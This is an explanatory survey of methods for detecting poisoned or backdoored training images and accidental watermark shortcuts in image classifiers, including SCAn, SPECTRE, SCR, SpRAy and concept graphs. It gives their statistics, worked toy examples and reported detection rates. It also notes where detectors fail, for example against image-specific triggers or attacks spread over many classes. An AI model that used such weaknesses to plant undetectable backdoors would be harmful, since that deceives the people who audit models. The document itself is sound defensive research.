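MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the classes' J values from their median. The constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the values are normally distributed. (Tang and colleagues standardise J_t beforehand, but this doesn't change J*_t because it shifts and scales all classes alike.) A single extreme class would distort a mean and standard deviation, but it barely affects the median or the MAD. SCAn reports a class as poisoned if J*_t exceeds e², or about 7.39.

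On GTSRB, Tang and colleagues compared detectors at thresholds that caught 95% of the target classes. Activation Clustering flagged 0% of clean classes under ordinary attacks but 77.5% under TaCT. SCAn flagged 0.15%.

SCAn has more trouble when there is little poison. If it separates the two groups correctly, the statistic comes to about

J_t ≈ (n₁ n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) · D²

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of clean and poisoned images and D is the distance between their centres in units of natural variation. In a class with 5,000 clean images, 500 poisoned images give about 455 D², while 50 give about 50 D². Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn needs around 50 poisoned images before it can reliably detect more when images arrive one by one.

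The assumption that all classes vary in the same way is most plausible for faces or traffic signs, where every class contains the same kind of object. It is less plausible for classes as different as frogs and trucks. SCAn still worked well against TaCT on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the assumption may not have to hold exactly.

### Whitening the features

SPECTRE, a method from 2021, does without clean reference images. It estimates how the clean images vary from the contaminated class itself, and then rescales the features so that the clean images vary equally in every direction. Statisticians call this whitening:

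h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2) (h − μ̂)

Here h is the list of features of an image, and μ̂ and Σ̂ are the estimated average and covariance of the clean images. In the lighting example, whitening divides the lighting coordinate by 10 and leaves the quiet coordinate unchanged. The variance falls to 1 in the lighting direction and stays at about 4.2 in the quiet direction, so the direction of greatest variance now separates the poisoned images from the clean ones.

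This works only if Σ̂ describes the clean images alone. If the auditor calculates an ordinary covariance from all the images, the whitening also corrects for the poison, and the variance becomes 1 in both directions. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) uses this to show that such whitening can fail. Once all directions have the same variance, the "direction of greatest variance" is effectively random, and in a space with many dimensions a random direction is likely to be nearly at right angles to the one that reveals the poison.

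SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which limits how far a minority of corrupt images can shift the estimate. The number of images such an estimator needs grows with the square of the number of features. In the original tests on CIFAR-10, the network produced 4,096 features for each image, but each class had only about 5,000 images, so SPECTRE first reduces the features to the k directions in which the class varies most. If k is too small, this step may discard the direction that reveals the poison, and if k is too large, the covariance estimate becomes unreliable. The algorithm tries a range of values for k and keeps the one with the highest average outlier score.

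The outlier score of an image is

τ = (h̃ᵀ Q h̃) / tr(Q), with Q = exp( α (C − I) / (‖C‖ − 1) )

In this formula, C is the covariance of the whitened features of all images, including poisoned ones, and ‖C‖ is its largest variance in any direction. I is the identity matrix, tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries, and α is a setting. If the whitening has worked, any variance above 1 comes from the poison, and Q gives extra weight to directions with that excess. With α at 0, all directions count equally. As α grows, the score approaches the one Spectral Signatures would give the whitened features, which uses only the direction with the largest variance. SPECTRE sets α to 4, so the direction with the largest excess gets a weight of e⁴, or about 55, and a direction with no excess gets a weight of 1. This intermediate setting accounts for attacks in which the poison stands out in several directions.

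One of the original tests added 125 poisoned images with a one-pixel trigger to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. Without whitening, the scoring removed none of the poisoned images. It removed 51 after whitening with an ordinary covariance and 124 after robust whitening.

Like Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE requires the auditor to supply the expected number of poisoned images, but it removes images only from the class with the highest average outlier score. Even a clean dataset has a class with the highest score, so this rule cannot show whether an attack took place. When Yang and colleagues tested SPECTRE, they gave it both the target class and the number of poisoned images.

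### Feature correlations, cluster centres and several layers

Some attackers use a neural network to generate a different trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image does not work on another. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, argue that the average features of poisoned and clean images then differ too little for SCAn to tell them apart. On GTSRB, SCAn's F1 score for identifying target classes fell from 96.2% with fixed triggers to 36.9% with image-specific ones. They also tested SCAn's assumption that the features follow a normal distribution. About 60% of the features failed the test at the 5% significance level, whereas only about 5% would fail by chance if the assumption held.

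Their own method, Beatrix, compares how features vary together. A layer of an image classifier has many channels, each recording how strongly one pattern appears at each position in the image. Beatrix multiplies each pair of channels position by position and puts the sums of the products in a table called a Gram matrix. It does the same with higher powers of the features, normally up to the fourth. It then measures how far each entry falls outside a range of ten MADs either side of the median for clean images of the same class. Poisoned images can therefore stand out even if their average features match those of clean images. On the attack that reduced SCAn's F1 score to 36.9%, Beatrix scored 91.1%. But the tables grow quickly with the number of channels, and in Guo and colleagues' experiments the method failed once there were more than about 9,000 features.

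Guo and colleagues' own method, CCA-UD, allows for several clusters in a clean class and tests how each cluster's features affect the classifier. It divides every class into clusters with DBSCAN, takes the centre of each cluster, and subtracts the centre of a few clean images from the same class. It then adds this difference to the features of clean images from other classes, and judges the cluster poisoned if a large proportion of them switch to the class under inspection. A cluster of vans within a class of cars should mostly pass this test, since adding a little "van" to the features of a frog is unlikely to make the classifier label it a car. But some natural features, such as the tennis ball in ImageNet, are strong enough to act as triggers, and a clean cluster whose images share one might fail.

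According to Yang and colleagues, FLARE (2025) looks for the abnormality in the combined activations of several layers, selecting the part of this feature space that best distinguishes the images. It needs no clean reference images, and it could in principle detect a trigger that leaves a clearer trace in an earlier layer than in the last one.

### A separate baseline for each image

SCAn and Beatrix compare an image with statistics shared by its whole class. Yang and colleagues argue that these statistics leave some natural variation unexplained, because clean images in the same class do not all vary in the same way. Their method, Semantic Counterfactual Residualization (SCR), builds a separate baseline for every image.

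It begins with a classifier trained on the suspect data, usually a ResNet-18, and takes the features from the network's last stage. Let h be the features of an inspected image and h_1 to h_m the features of the clean reference images with the same label. SCR looks for weights α_1 to α_m that minimise

‖h − Σ_j α_j h_j‖² + λ Σ_j α_j²

where every weight must be at least zero and the weights must add up to 1. The first term measures how poorly the weighted mix of references matches the inspected image. The second, whose strength is λ, discourages a mix that depends on one or two references. Because of the constraints on the weights, the mix always lies between the references and cannot extrapolate beyond them. SCR might rebuild a grey cat seen from the side out of several grey cats and several side views. But if none of the references contains the trigger, no mix of them should reproduce the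 network's response to it. The part of the image that the mix fails to reproduce is the residual:

r = h − Σ_j α_j h_j

In a toy example with two features, the first records how pale a cat's coat is and the second responds to the trigger. The two clean references are at (0, 0) and (10, 0), so a mix can produce any point on the line between them. With λ at zero, SCR approximates a poisoned cat at (2, 4) with 80% of the first reference and 20% of the second, which gives (2, 0) and leaves a residual of (0, 4). The table shows this image and three others, with the score that SCR eventually uses in the last column.

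| Image | Features | Distance from average reference | Rebuilt as | Residual | Length of residual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean cat | (3, 0) | 2 | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Very pale clean cat | (15, 0) | 10 | (10, 0) | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 |
| Dark poisoned cat | (2, 4) | 5 | (2, 0) | (0, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Pale poisoned cat | (8, 4) | 5 | (8, 0) | (0, 4) | 4 | 4 |

The very pale cat is farthest from the average reference. It also has the longest residual, because it is paler than both references, so no mix of them can match it. A detector that flagged images by either distance would flag this clean cat before the two poisoned ones.

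To avoid this, SCR looks for a residual that many images share. For each class, it describes the residuals as a mixture of two groups:

p(r) = (1 − π) N(r; 0, I) + π N(r; u, I)

Here N(r; u, I) is a normal distribution centred on u with a variance of 1 in every direction, and π is the share of images in the shifted group. Residuals should lie around zero for clean images and around a common shift u for poisoned ones. SCR estimates π and u with the expectation-maximisation algorithm. The algorithm starts from a guess, calculates how likely each image is to belong to the shifted group, and re-estimates u as the average residual weighted by these probabilities, repeating the last two steps until the values barely change.

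With enough poisoned cats in the toy class, u would settle near (0, 4). The very pale cat's residual is 5 units from zero but 6.4 from (0, 4), so the algorithm would assign it to the group around zero.

### Screening classes and flagging images

The mixture model finds some shift in every class, because some clean images always happen to deviate in the same direction. SCR therefore screens the classes before it judges individual images. It measures the strength of the shift in class c as

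U_c = ‖u_c‖ / √d

where d is the number of features, and converts this to

Z_c = (U_c − median(U)) / MAD

with a small lower limit on the MAD to prevent division by zero. Only classes with a Z_c above 10 go on to the next step. If the median strength is 0.30 and the MAD is 0.02, for example, a class needs a strength above 0.50. Without this screening, SCR flagged 47% to 63% of the clean images, depending on the dataset.

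In the classes that remain, SCR scores each image by how far its residual extends in the direction of the shared shift:

s = (u_c / ‖u_c‖) · r

In the toy example, this direction is (0, 1), so both poisoned cats score 4 and the very pale cat scores 0.

The clean references also provide the cut-off. SCR rebuilds each reference from the others, since it could otherwise rebuild the reference from itself and leave almost nothing over. It then scores the resulting residuals and flags every inspected image whose score exceeds

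s̄ + t · σ · √(1 + 1/m)

where s̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the m reference scores, and t is the 99th percentile of Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With 30 references, the cut-off lies 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If a class of cats had 30 references whose scores averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, SCR would flag every cat that scored above 2.0.

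In theory, 1% of the clean images in a screened class exceed this cut-off. The true share can be higher because SCR fits the direction u to the inspected images. Chance patterns in those images influence u and raise the images' scores along it, but they don't raise the references' scores.

### How much each part of SCR contributes

Yang and colleagues compared SCR with eight other detectors, and SCR detected at least 98% of the poisoned images under every attack. They also replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table shows each version's average true positive rate across attacks.

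| Version of SCR | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Baseline is the average of the five nearest references | 80.1% | 88.4% | 65.6% |
| Baseline is the average of all references | 90.5% | 77.5% | 44.4% |
| Baseline is the single nearest reference | 18.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Images flagged by length of residual | 70.2% | 16.0% | 25.5% |

The results support both of the method's main ideas. A baseline fitted to each image works much better than a fixed average on the two datasets with many classes, and the direction of a residual is far more informative than its length. But fitting the baseline to each image is not enough by itself, because using only the nearest reference, which also differs for each image, gave the worst results. A single reference differs from the inspected image in many ways unrelated to any trigger, which may leave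 too much natural variation in the residuals for a shared shift to stand out.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the steps with a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 that uses an attribute of the image content as the trigger, with 10% contamination. The clean and poisoned images of the target class overlapped in a plot of the original features but separated more clearly in the residuals. Only the target class passed the screening.

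SCR does not seem to depend on one type of network. With three other architectures, the average true positive rate stayed above 98.9% on all three datasets. The method's developers made all these measurements and also chose the attacks.

### What the auditor has to supply

Unlike SPECTRE, most of these methods don't need a guess at the number of poisoned images, but they do need clean reference images. The table lists what five of the methods require. It omits FLARE because Yang and colleagues say only that FLARE needs no clean images.

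| Method | Clean images | Number of poisoned images | Target classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 0.3% to 10% of the dataset in tests | Not needed | Fewer than half of all classes |
| SPECTRE | None | Needed | One |
| Beatrix | 8 to 30 per class in tests | Not needed | Fewer than half of all classes |
| CCA-UD | A small set per class | Not needed | Tests each class separately |
| SCR | 30 per class | Not needed | One |

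Tang and colleagues consider it reasonable to require a clean set of images, because model providers often keep a small one for testing. Such a test set helps only if its images come from a more trustworthy source than the training data. Otherwise the auditor has to check images by hand, and Ma and colleagues note that people can hardly filter out invisible triggers.

The references may not need to be perfectly clean. SCAn still identified the target class when up to 17% of the images in its clean set were poisoned, and Beatrix still worked when up to 5 of the 30 references per class were poisoned. If 10% of a class is poisoned and the auditor draws 30 images from it at random without checking them, the chance of drawing more than five poisoned images is about 7%. Beatrix would therefore usually stay within the range that Ma and colleagues tested. If 30% of the class is poisoned, the auditor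 would draw nine poisoned images on average, well outside that range.

SCR could be more sensitive to such mistakes, because a poisoned reference lets the mix reproduce part of the trigger. If the toy example had a third reference at (5, 4), the residuals of both poisoned cats would shrink from length 4 to about 1.9.

References must also cover the variety within each class. If no reference shows a hairless cat, all the hairless cats may have similar residuals, which is the pattern SCR is designed to detect. If 5% of the cats are hairless, a random set of 30 references has a 21% chance of including none. Larger reference sets reduce this risk, and Yang and colleagues found that they also lowered the false positive rate.

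Very small reference sets also raise SCR's cut-off. With three references instead of 30, it rises from 2.5 to about 8 standard deviations above the mean, because three scores are too few to estimate the normal range well. Poisoned images are then much more likely to fall below it and be missed. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the true positive rate improved up to about 30 references per class and changed little after that.

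Accidental marks pose a different problem, because a reference image with no planted trigger can still carry a website's logo. If the logo appears in a tenth of the class, about three of 30 randomly chosen references will contain it. SCR can then use those references to rebuild other images that contain the logo, which removes some of the evidence from the residuals. An auditor looking for such marks would do better to take the references from another source, but those references would then differ from the dataset in other ways.

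SCAn, Beatrix and SCR can handle only a limited number of target classes because they flag a class if it differs strongly from the median class, so most classes have to be clean. On GTSRB, with clean images equal to 1% of the training set, SCAn began to miss target classes when the attacker planted eight or more triggers, each for a different class. It needed clean images equal to 18% of the training set to handle an attack on 21 of the 43 classes.

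An attacker can defeat the comparison by targeting more than half of the classes, but when Tang and colleagues tried this on ImageNet, the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.1%, and the success rate of the triggers fell from 99.3% to 58.4%.

Datasets with only two classes, such as medical scans labelled "disease" or "no disease", are a problem even with a single target. The median lies halfway between the values of the two classes, and each value differs from it by one MAD. In SCR, one class gets a Z_c of 1 and the other a Z_c of −1, so neither can reach the threshold of 10, however strong the backdoor is. SCAn's J* would be 0.67 for both classes, against a threshold of 7.39. When Tang and colleagues tested SCAn on a dataset of dogs and fish, they compared the two J values directly. The poisoned class had a much higher value, but an auditor who does not know whether the data is poisoned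 would have no threshold for deciding how large a difference is suspicious.

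## The view that a planted mark shows in what the model relies on

Suppose that one in five horse pictures in a dataset has a photographer's name in the corner, and that all of them really show horses. The detectors described so far look for images whose internal features lie apart from the rest of their class. A few letters may not shift the features of these pictures far enough from those of other horses to form a separate cluster. But if the classifier uses the letters, its output depends partly on the corner for these pictures and on the animal for the others. An auditor can look for that difference by comparing what the classifier relied on for each image.

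Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, tested whether Spectral Signatures can find a mark on correctly labelled images. They added a grey 3-by-3-pixel patch to images in two copies of CIFAR-10. In one copy, they patched a quarter of the airplanes and kept the labels. In the other, they patched 10% of all images and relabelled them as airplanes. They measured the results by the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen marked image gets a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen unmarked one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

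The AUC was 1.0 for the relabelled images and about 0.5 for the correctly labelled ones. Anders and colleagues explain the gap much as Qi and colleagues do, by arguing that only a false label forces the network to respond strongly to the patch.

The comparison was not quite even, because the relabelled images made up about half of everything labelled "airplane", twice the share of marked images in the other copy. Both networks were also poor classifiers, with accuracies of 49.1% and 46.6%. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, found correctly labelled triggers in the internal features early in training. The experiment therefore shows that a correctly labelled mark can escape a search of the features, but not that such marks always do.

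### The source tag on the horses

Researchers found the best-known accidental mark using relevance maps. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. They were a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of program that uses statistics of small image regions. Both recognised horses very accurately on the test images.

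The neural network's relevance map highlighted the horse and its rider. For certain images, the Fisher vector classifier's map instead highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner, a line of text giving the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse images had a tag like this, and it was distinctive of that class. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, nobody had noticed this before, since people rarely look through a whole dataset.

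They then changed the images to check that the tag mattered. Cutting it out of horse pictures made the Fisher vector classifier much less likely to label them "horse", but hardly affected the neural network. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's output from "car" to "horse", so the tag worked like a trigger although nobody had planted it as one.

Lapuschkin and colleagues call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that became famous in Germany in the early 1900s for seeming to do arithmetic. The horse was reading the questioner's body language.

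A weakness of this approach is that a relevance map describes only one trained model, and another model trained on the same images may use a mark that the first one ignored. In the horse case, an auditor who had trained only the neural network would have seen maps that highlighted the horses and riders and concluded that the class was fine.

Anomaly detectors learn only what normal images look like and flag anything that departs from it. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) report in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* that these detectors can also rely too heavily on watermarks.

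### How a relevance map divides up an output

Lapuschkin and colleagues drew their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the classifier's score for a class and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit in a layer receives

R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_k z_kj ) · R_j

where R_j is the relevance of unit j in the layer above, z_ij is the amount that unit i contributed to unit j, and the sum over k adds up the contributions of all units to j. Suppose that a network gives "horse" a score of 10, of which 8 came from a unit that responds to the tag and 2 from a unit that responds to manes. These units receive relevances of 8 and 2, and each passes its share down to the units that activated it.

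No relevance disappears on the way, so the values of all the pixels add up to the original score. A pixel can have a negative value, which means it counted against the class.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Looking at relevance maps one by one is slow, and an inspector may not notice that a small group of them has something in common. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which groups the maps automatically. It has five steps:

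1. Compute a relevance map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to the ones most similar to it, and divide the resulting network of links into clusters.
4. Measure how clearly the clusters separate, and rank the classes by this measure.
5. Look at the images and maps in the clusters of the highest-ranking classes.

Step 3 uses spectral clustering, which turns the links into a matrix and calculates its eigenvalues. If the maps form four groups with no links between them, four eigenvalues are zero and the fifth is larger. If there are a few links between the groups, the first four eigenvalues are close to zero and there is still a jump before the fifth. Lapuschkin and colleagues call this jump an eigengap. A large eigengap indicates that the classifier recognises the class in several distinct ways.

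SpRAy found four clusters in the Fisher vector classifier's relevance maps for horse images. In one, the relevant pixels belonged to the horse and rider, and in another to wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. In the other two, they belonged to a source tag, with one cluster for upright pictures and one for wide ones. These clusters were probably separate because the tag ends up in a different place when the maps are shrunk to a common shape. The method compares maps position by position, so it suits marks that stay in one place.

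SpRAy also revealed a mark that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected relevance maps for all 20 classes by eye. The neural network accepted only square images, so they had padded the others at the edges. Pictures of aeroplanes mostly have plain blue sky at their borders, which gave the padding a characteristic look, and the network had learned to use it. The large eigengaps for the aeroplane class drew the researchers' attention to the padding, and changing its type then strongly affected the network's output.

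In this case the mark came from the way the images were prepared. The original photographs did not contain it, so an auditor who examined only those files would not have found it.

### Ten deliberately coloured classes

An auditor who finds a tag and a border with SpRAy still doesn't know how many other marks it missed. Anders and colleagues tested the method on marks they had planted themselves in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They made ten versions of the dataset, in each of which they coloured about 20% of the images of one digit and left the rest white, and trained a network on each version. They then coloured the whole test set to see how strongly each network relied on the colour. On ordinary test images, the networks were 98% to 99% accurate.

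SpRAy separated the coloured images from the white ones for six of the ten digits (0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9). For all of these except 1, the network also relied heavily on the colour, and its accuracy on the coloured test set fell below 30%.

The networks for 2 and 4 had learned little or nothing from the colour, so SpRAy had little to find. SpRAy did fail on the 8, because that network often labelled coloured digits as 8 but its relevance maps showed no sign of two groups. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a mark even if the network has learned it.

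The 2 and the 4 count as misses if the auditor has to certify the dataset, because another network might learn the colour. An auditor who only wants to know whether this network is safe could accept the result. Anders and colleagues report scores only for the coloured digits, so the experiment provides no false positive rate for classes.

### From 20 classes to 1,000

Reading the eigenvalues by eye is feasible for 20 classes, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes and more than a million training images. Anders and colleagues replaced this step with an automatic score based on Fisher discriminant analysis, which looks for the directions that best separate a set of clusters. With a single direction, the score is essentially

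separation = Σ_k (μ_k − μ)² / Σ_k Σ_i (x_i − μ_k)²

where μ_k is the average of cluster k, μ is the overall average, and the inner sum on the bottom runs over the points x_i in cluster k. Two clusters at −1 and 1 and at 9 and 11 score 50/4, or 12.5. If the second cluster lies at 1 and 3 instead, the score falls to 2/4, or 0.5. Anders and colleagues divide each class into clusters in several ways and average the scores. They then rank the classes by this average, which they call τ.

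They applied the method to VGG-16, a widely used network trained on ImageNet. The class "laptop" had a very high score because many of its images showed the lid of the same computer from the same angle on a white background, with only the pattern on the lid changing. Other high-scoring classes contained a watermark on garbage trucks and a group of shop-window mannequins wearing stoles.

To check the ranking, they inspected 103 classes by hand: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. In each group they compared the scores with their own judgement of whether a class contained a suspicious mark. The agreement was good among the top 20 but essentially random in the other two groups, and even a few of the lowest-scoring classes contained marks.

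The random group is the most informative for an auditor because it resembles the whole dataset. In that group, a higher score did not make a mark noticeably more likely. So the ranking is a good way to choose which classes to look at first, but an auditor who stops after the top 20 has no basis for calling the other 980 clean. The judgements were also subjective, as Anders and colleagues say.

Legitimate images can also produce high scores. Anders and colleagues repeated the analysis using relevance at intermediate layers of the network instead of at the pixels. The class "swimming trunks" separated best at one of these layers, and they ranked its 32 clusters by how much each contributed to the score. The top two contained valid pictures of swimming trunks, and only the third, which showed bare male upper bodies, was suspicious, so a person still has to decide which clusters are legitimate.

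### The characters on the cartons

SpRAy also led Anders and colleagues to the class "carton", which contained two watermarks. One was a line of Chinese characters across the centre of the image. The other, in Latin letters at the bottom right, came from the shopping site Alibaba and also appeared in many other classes. The relevance maps highlighted the Chinese characters, so the network seemed to use them to recognise cartons.

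To test this, they cut the watermark out of an image and pasted it onto others. They continued training one copy of the network on 100 classes, adding the watermark to images of every class so that it no longer indicated a carton. They gave a control copy the same amount of training without adding the watermark. The two copies were about equally accurate on ordinary validation images, but when every validation image carried the watermark, the copy trained with it was clearly more accurate. This means the watermark had been causing errors in the control copy.

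In the same test, pasting the watermark from garbage truck images onto other images barely reduced accuracy, although the relevance maps had strongly highlighted it too. The Alibaba watermark also had little effect, perhaps because it is small, sits near the edge where cropping often removes it, and is not specific to one class. A bright patch on a relevance map is therefore only a reason to suspect a mark, and the auditor has to change the images to confirm it.

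Even that test doesn't establish that a mark is spurious. Pasting the pattern of interlocking pieces from the class "jigsaw puzzle" onto other images made the control's accuracy collapse, but that pattern is often the only thing in a picture that identifies it as a puzzle.

Some marks can't be cut out and pasted. A mannequin's head looks different in every picture, so Anders and colleagues represented it as a direction in the network's internal features. They trained a simple linear classifier to separate the features of stoles with mannequin heads from those without, and took the direction v, of length 1, at right angles to its dividing surface. They could then add the mark to any image by shifting its features along v, or remove it with

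h(x) = x − v(v · x) + v(v · z)

where x is the list of features and z is the average for images without the mark. This sets the amount of "mannequin head" to its normal level and leaves all other directions unchanged.

Adding the direction at one intermediate layer lowered the average score of the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48, where 1 is the maximum, and raised the score for "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. Removing the direction brought the scores to 0.87 and 0.11. This recovery is expected because the same direction was added and removed, but the rise in "stole" shows that the network associated the direction with that class. The relevance maps suggested that v captured the heads more precisely at a deeper layer, whereas simple marks such as borders were clearest near the input.

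### Filters that respond to watermarks in several classes

A relevance map shows where the important pixels are, but not what the network detected there. If the map highlights the middle of a carton, the auditor can't tell whether the network responded to the cardboard or to the characters printed over it. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) address this in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* by drawing a separate map for each filter (also called a channel).

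Concept Relevance Propagation works like the ordinary method, except that at a chosen layer it lets relevance through only selected filters:

R_(i←j) = ( z_ij / z_j ) · m_j · R_j

Here R_(i←j) is the relevance that unit j passes to unit i, z_j is the total of all contributions to j, and m_j is 1 if j belongs to a selected filter and 0 otherwise. The resulting map shows only the pixels that influenced the output through that filter. Following the relevance back through several layers also produces a graph of concepts.

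Achtibat and colleagues find out what a filter detects by collecting the images in which the filter contributed most to the output. Earlier methods collected the images that activated the filter most strongly, but a filter can respond strongly to something that doesn't affect the output. When they chose images by activation, several filters seemed to detect white strokes in general. Choosing images by contribution showed that the network mainly used these filters for strokes in written characters.

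Achtibat and colleagues used a version of VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and a picture of a safe with a watermark across the middle. They identified the 20 filters with the most relevance in the watermarked area and switched them off one after another by setting their outputs to zero. The filters had supported the answer "safe", but they were not decisive, because the network could also recognise the safe itself. The test used a single image, and Achtibat and colleagues mention another example with a much stronger dependence. Switching off a filter also removes any legitimate evidence it carries, so the test may overstate the watermark's influence.

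They then searched for other classes in which one of the filters, number 361, was important. It responded to similar watermarks in images of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. Many of these watermarks were thin white lettering that is hard to see.

A watermark can be useful to a network without being specific to one class. A mark shared by six of 1,000 classes doesn't help distinguish a whistle from a mop if both carry it, but it makes the other 994 classes less likely, so using it still lowers the training loss. An auditor who expects each mark to indicate one class could overlook this pattern. The pattern also conflicts with the assumption of a single target class in both SPECTRE and SCR.

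The network also had legitimate uses for filter 361, such as recognising puma whiskers and spider-web threads. Deleting the filter would therefore impair its recognition of other classes, and an auditor can't call a filter suspicious simply because it responds to watermarks. Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting only the affected classes.

### Separating the watermark from the carton

One filter can serve several purposes, and a watermark can be spread over several filters. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) therefore look for groups of directions in a layer's features instead of single filters. They divide the feature space into a few subspaces at right angles to one another, so that each accounts for a different part of the classifier's answer.

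Let a be the activations at one position in the layer. Let c be a list of the same length that describes how the output responds to them, calculated by dividing the relevance of each unit by its activation. For a subspace consisting of a single direction u, the relevance is

R = (u · a)(u · c)

The product is large only if the image contains the pattern and the output responds to it. Principal component analysis uses only the activations a, so it can pick out variation that has no effect on the classifier. For larger subspaces, the method sums these products over several directions. It adjusts the directions until each subspace is highly relevant to some images and no subspace dominates the rest.

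Chormai and colleagues applied the method to the carton class in VGG-16. They usually train it on 500 images per class, with activations from 20 positions in each image. When they used four subspaces, one picked out the Chinese characters in the watermark. Its relevance distinguished watermarked cartons from others with an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for the best of the four clusters that SpRAy made from the relevance maps. This means the subspace ranked an unmarked carton above a watermarked one about 9% of the time, and SpRAy did so about 16% of the time.

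The method found the four subspaces without labels, but Chormai and colleagues already knew about the watermark when they looked for it among them. The AUC also combines results across all thresholds, and an auditor would have to choose one threshold to know how many watermarked images the method misses and how many clean ones it flags.

They next tested whether the subspace could undo the watermark's effect. They took images of cartons and four classes the network tends to confuse with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. The network classified about 82% of the clean images correctly. After they pasted Chinese watermarks onto 25% of the non-carton images, accuracy fell to about 76%.

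They then subtracted the suspicious subspace's relevance from the score for "carton", but only the part that exceeded its average over the training cartons. This raised accuracy on the watermarked data by 3.6 percentage points, recovering somewhat more than half of the accuracy lost to the watermarks. Retraining the last layer on watermarked images raised it by 4.8 points, but for that the auditor needs a copy of the mark to paste onto images.

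### How often people read the maps correctly

The findings on horses, aeroplanes and safes are examples without error rates. The carton test and the check of 103 ImageNet classes measured rankings. All these methods also depend on a person to draw a conclusion from the maps, and Achtibat and colleagues measured how often people did this correctly.

The researchers trained two image classifiers, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the picture. Participants saw an explanation of one classifier's output for a bordered image and had to say whether the border had affected that output. Some saw a Concept Relevance Propagation explanation with example images. Others saw a single map from an established method, such as Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions, or Integrated Gradients, which scores individual pixels. The table converts the published rates into misses and false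 alarms.

| Explanation | Border mattered, participant said no | Border did not matter, participant said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Relevance Propagation | 10.9% | 27.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 25.1% | 47.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 46.3% | 50.3% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

Even with the best explanations, participants wrongly blamed the border more than a quarter of the time. They also knew from the question which mark to look for, which an auditor would not, so the results can't show whether they would have noticed an unknown one.

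The participants who saw Integrated Gradients maps did little better than guessing but reported the highest confidence of any group, about 77%.

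## Concept graphs that trace which features lead to which class

Achtibat and colleagues had to search other classes to find that a filter active on a watermarked safe also responded to watermarks on whistles and mops. A concept graph would record such connections in one place, so an auditor could follow the edges from a watermark to every class it affects.

An auditor can also learn more from a graph than from a cluster of images. If a fifth of the horse pictures form their own cluster, the auditor knows they have something in common but still has to compare them to find out what. In a graph, the node for the source tag would show cut-outs of the tag, and its edge to "horse" would indicate whether the classifier uses it. The auditor could then look through the nodes of a class instead of its images.

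### Building a Visual Concept Connectome

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) builds a graph of this kind in three steps from a trained network, a choice of layers and 50 images of one class. Users don't have to list the concepts in advance.

The first step divides each image into segments by grouping positions where the network computes similar features. It starts at the deepest selected layer, then subdivides each segment using the features of the selected layer before it. The silhouette score, which Activation Clustering also uses to judge whether a class is poisoned, determines the number of segments. In a ResNet-50 with four selected layers, an average segment covers about 48% of the image at the deepest layer and 4% at the earliest.

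The second step groups segments from different images into concepts. To keep a segment's surroundings from affecting its features, the method blacks out everything outside the segment, resizes the result and runs it through the network again. It then averages each segment's features over all positions and clusters the segments with k-means. Each cluster is a concept, represented by its centre.

The third step calculates the edges. Suppose the earlier concept is "wheel" and the later one is "wheel on the road". As Anders and colleagues did for mannequin heads, the method trains a linear classifier, here to tell wheel segments from random images by their features at the earlier layer, and takes from it a direction v that points towards "wheel". For each segment x of the later concept, the method calculates whether a small shift along v would bring the segment closer to q, the centre of that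 concept:

S(x) = −∇‖f(x) − q‖ · v

Here f(x) is the list of features at the later layer, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the features at the earlier one. S(x) is positive if the shift brings the segment closer. (Kowal and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, but their description requires it.) The edge weight is the share of segments that move closer:

e = (number of segments with S(x) > 0) / (number of segments)

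If 45 of 50 segments move closer, the weight is 0.9. For edges that lead to the class itself, the method checks whether the shift raises the class score. It repeats the calculation with 20 sets of random images and uses a t-test to discard edges that could be due to chance.

The weight measures how often a concept raises a class's score, not by how much. A logo that raised the "horse" score very slightly in every picture would get a weight of 1, while one that raised it greatly in 60% of pictures would get 0.6.

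### What the connectome shows about a class

In a VGG-16 network, the graph for "tow truck" shows wheels and patches of asphalt combining into a concept of wheels on a road. At the last layer, one concept covers the trucks and another covers the surroundings, including roads, trees and people. Both contribute strongly to the class. The graph therefore reveals that the network relies on the background, even though no one asked about it.

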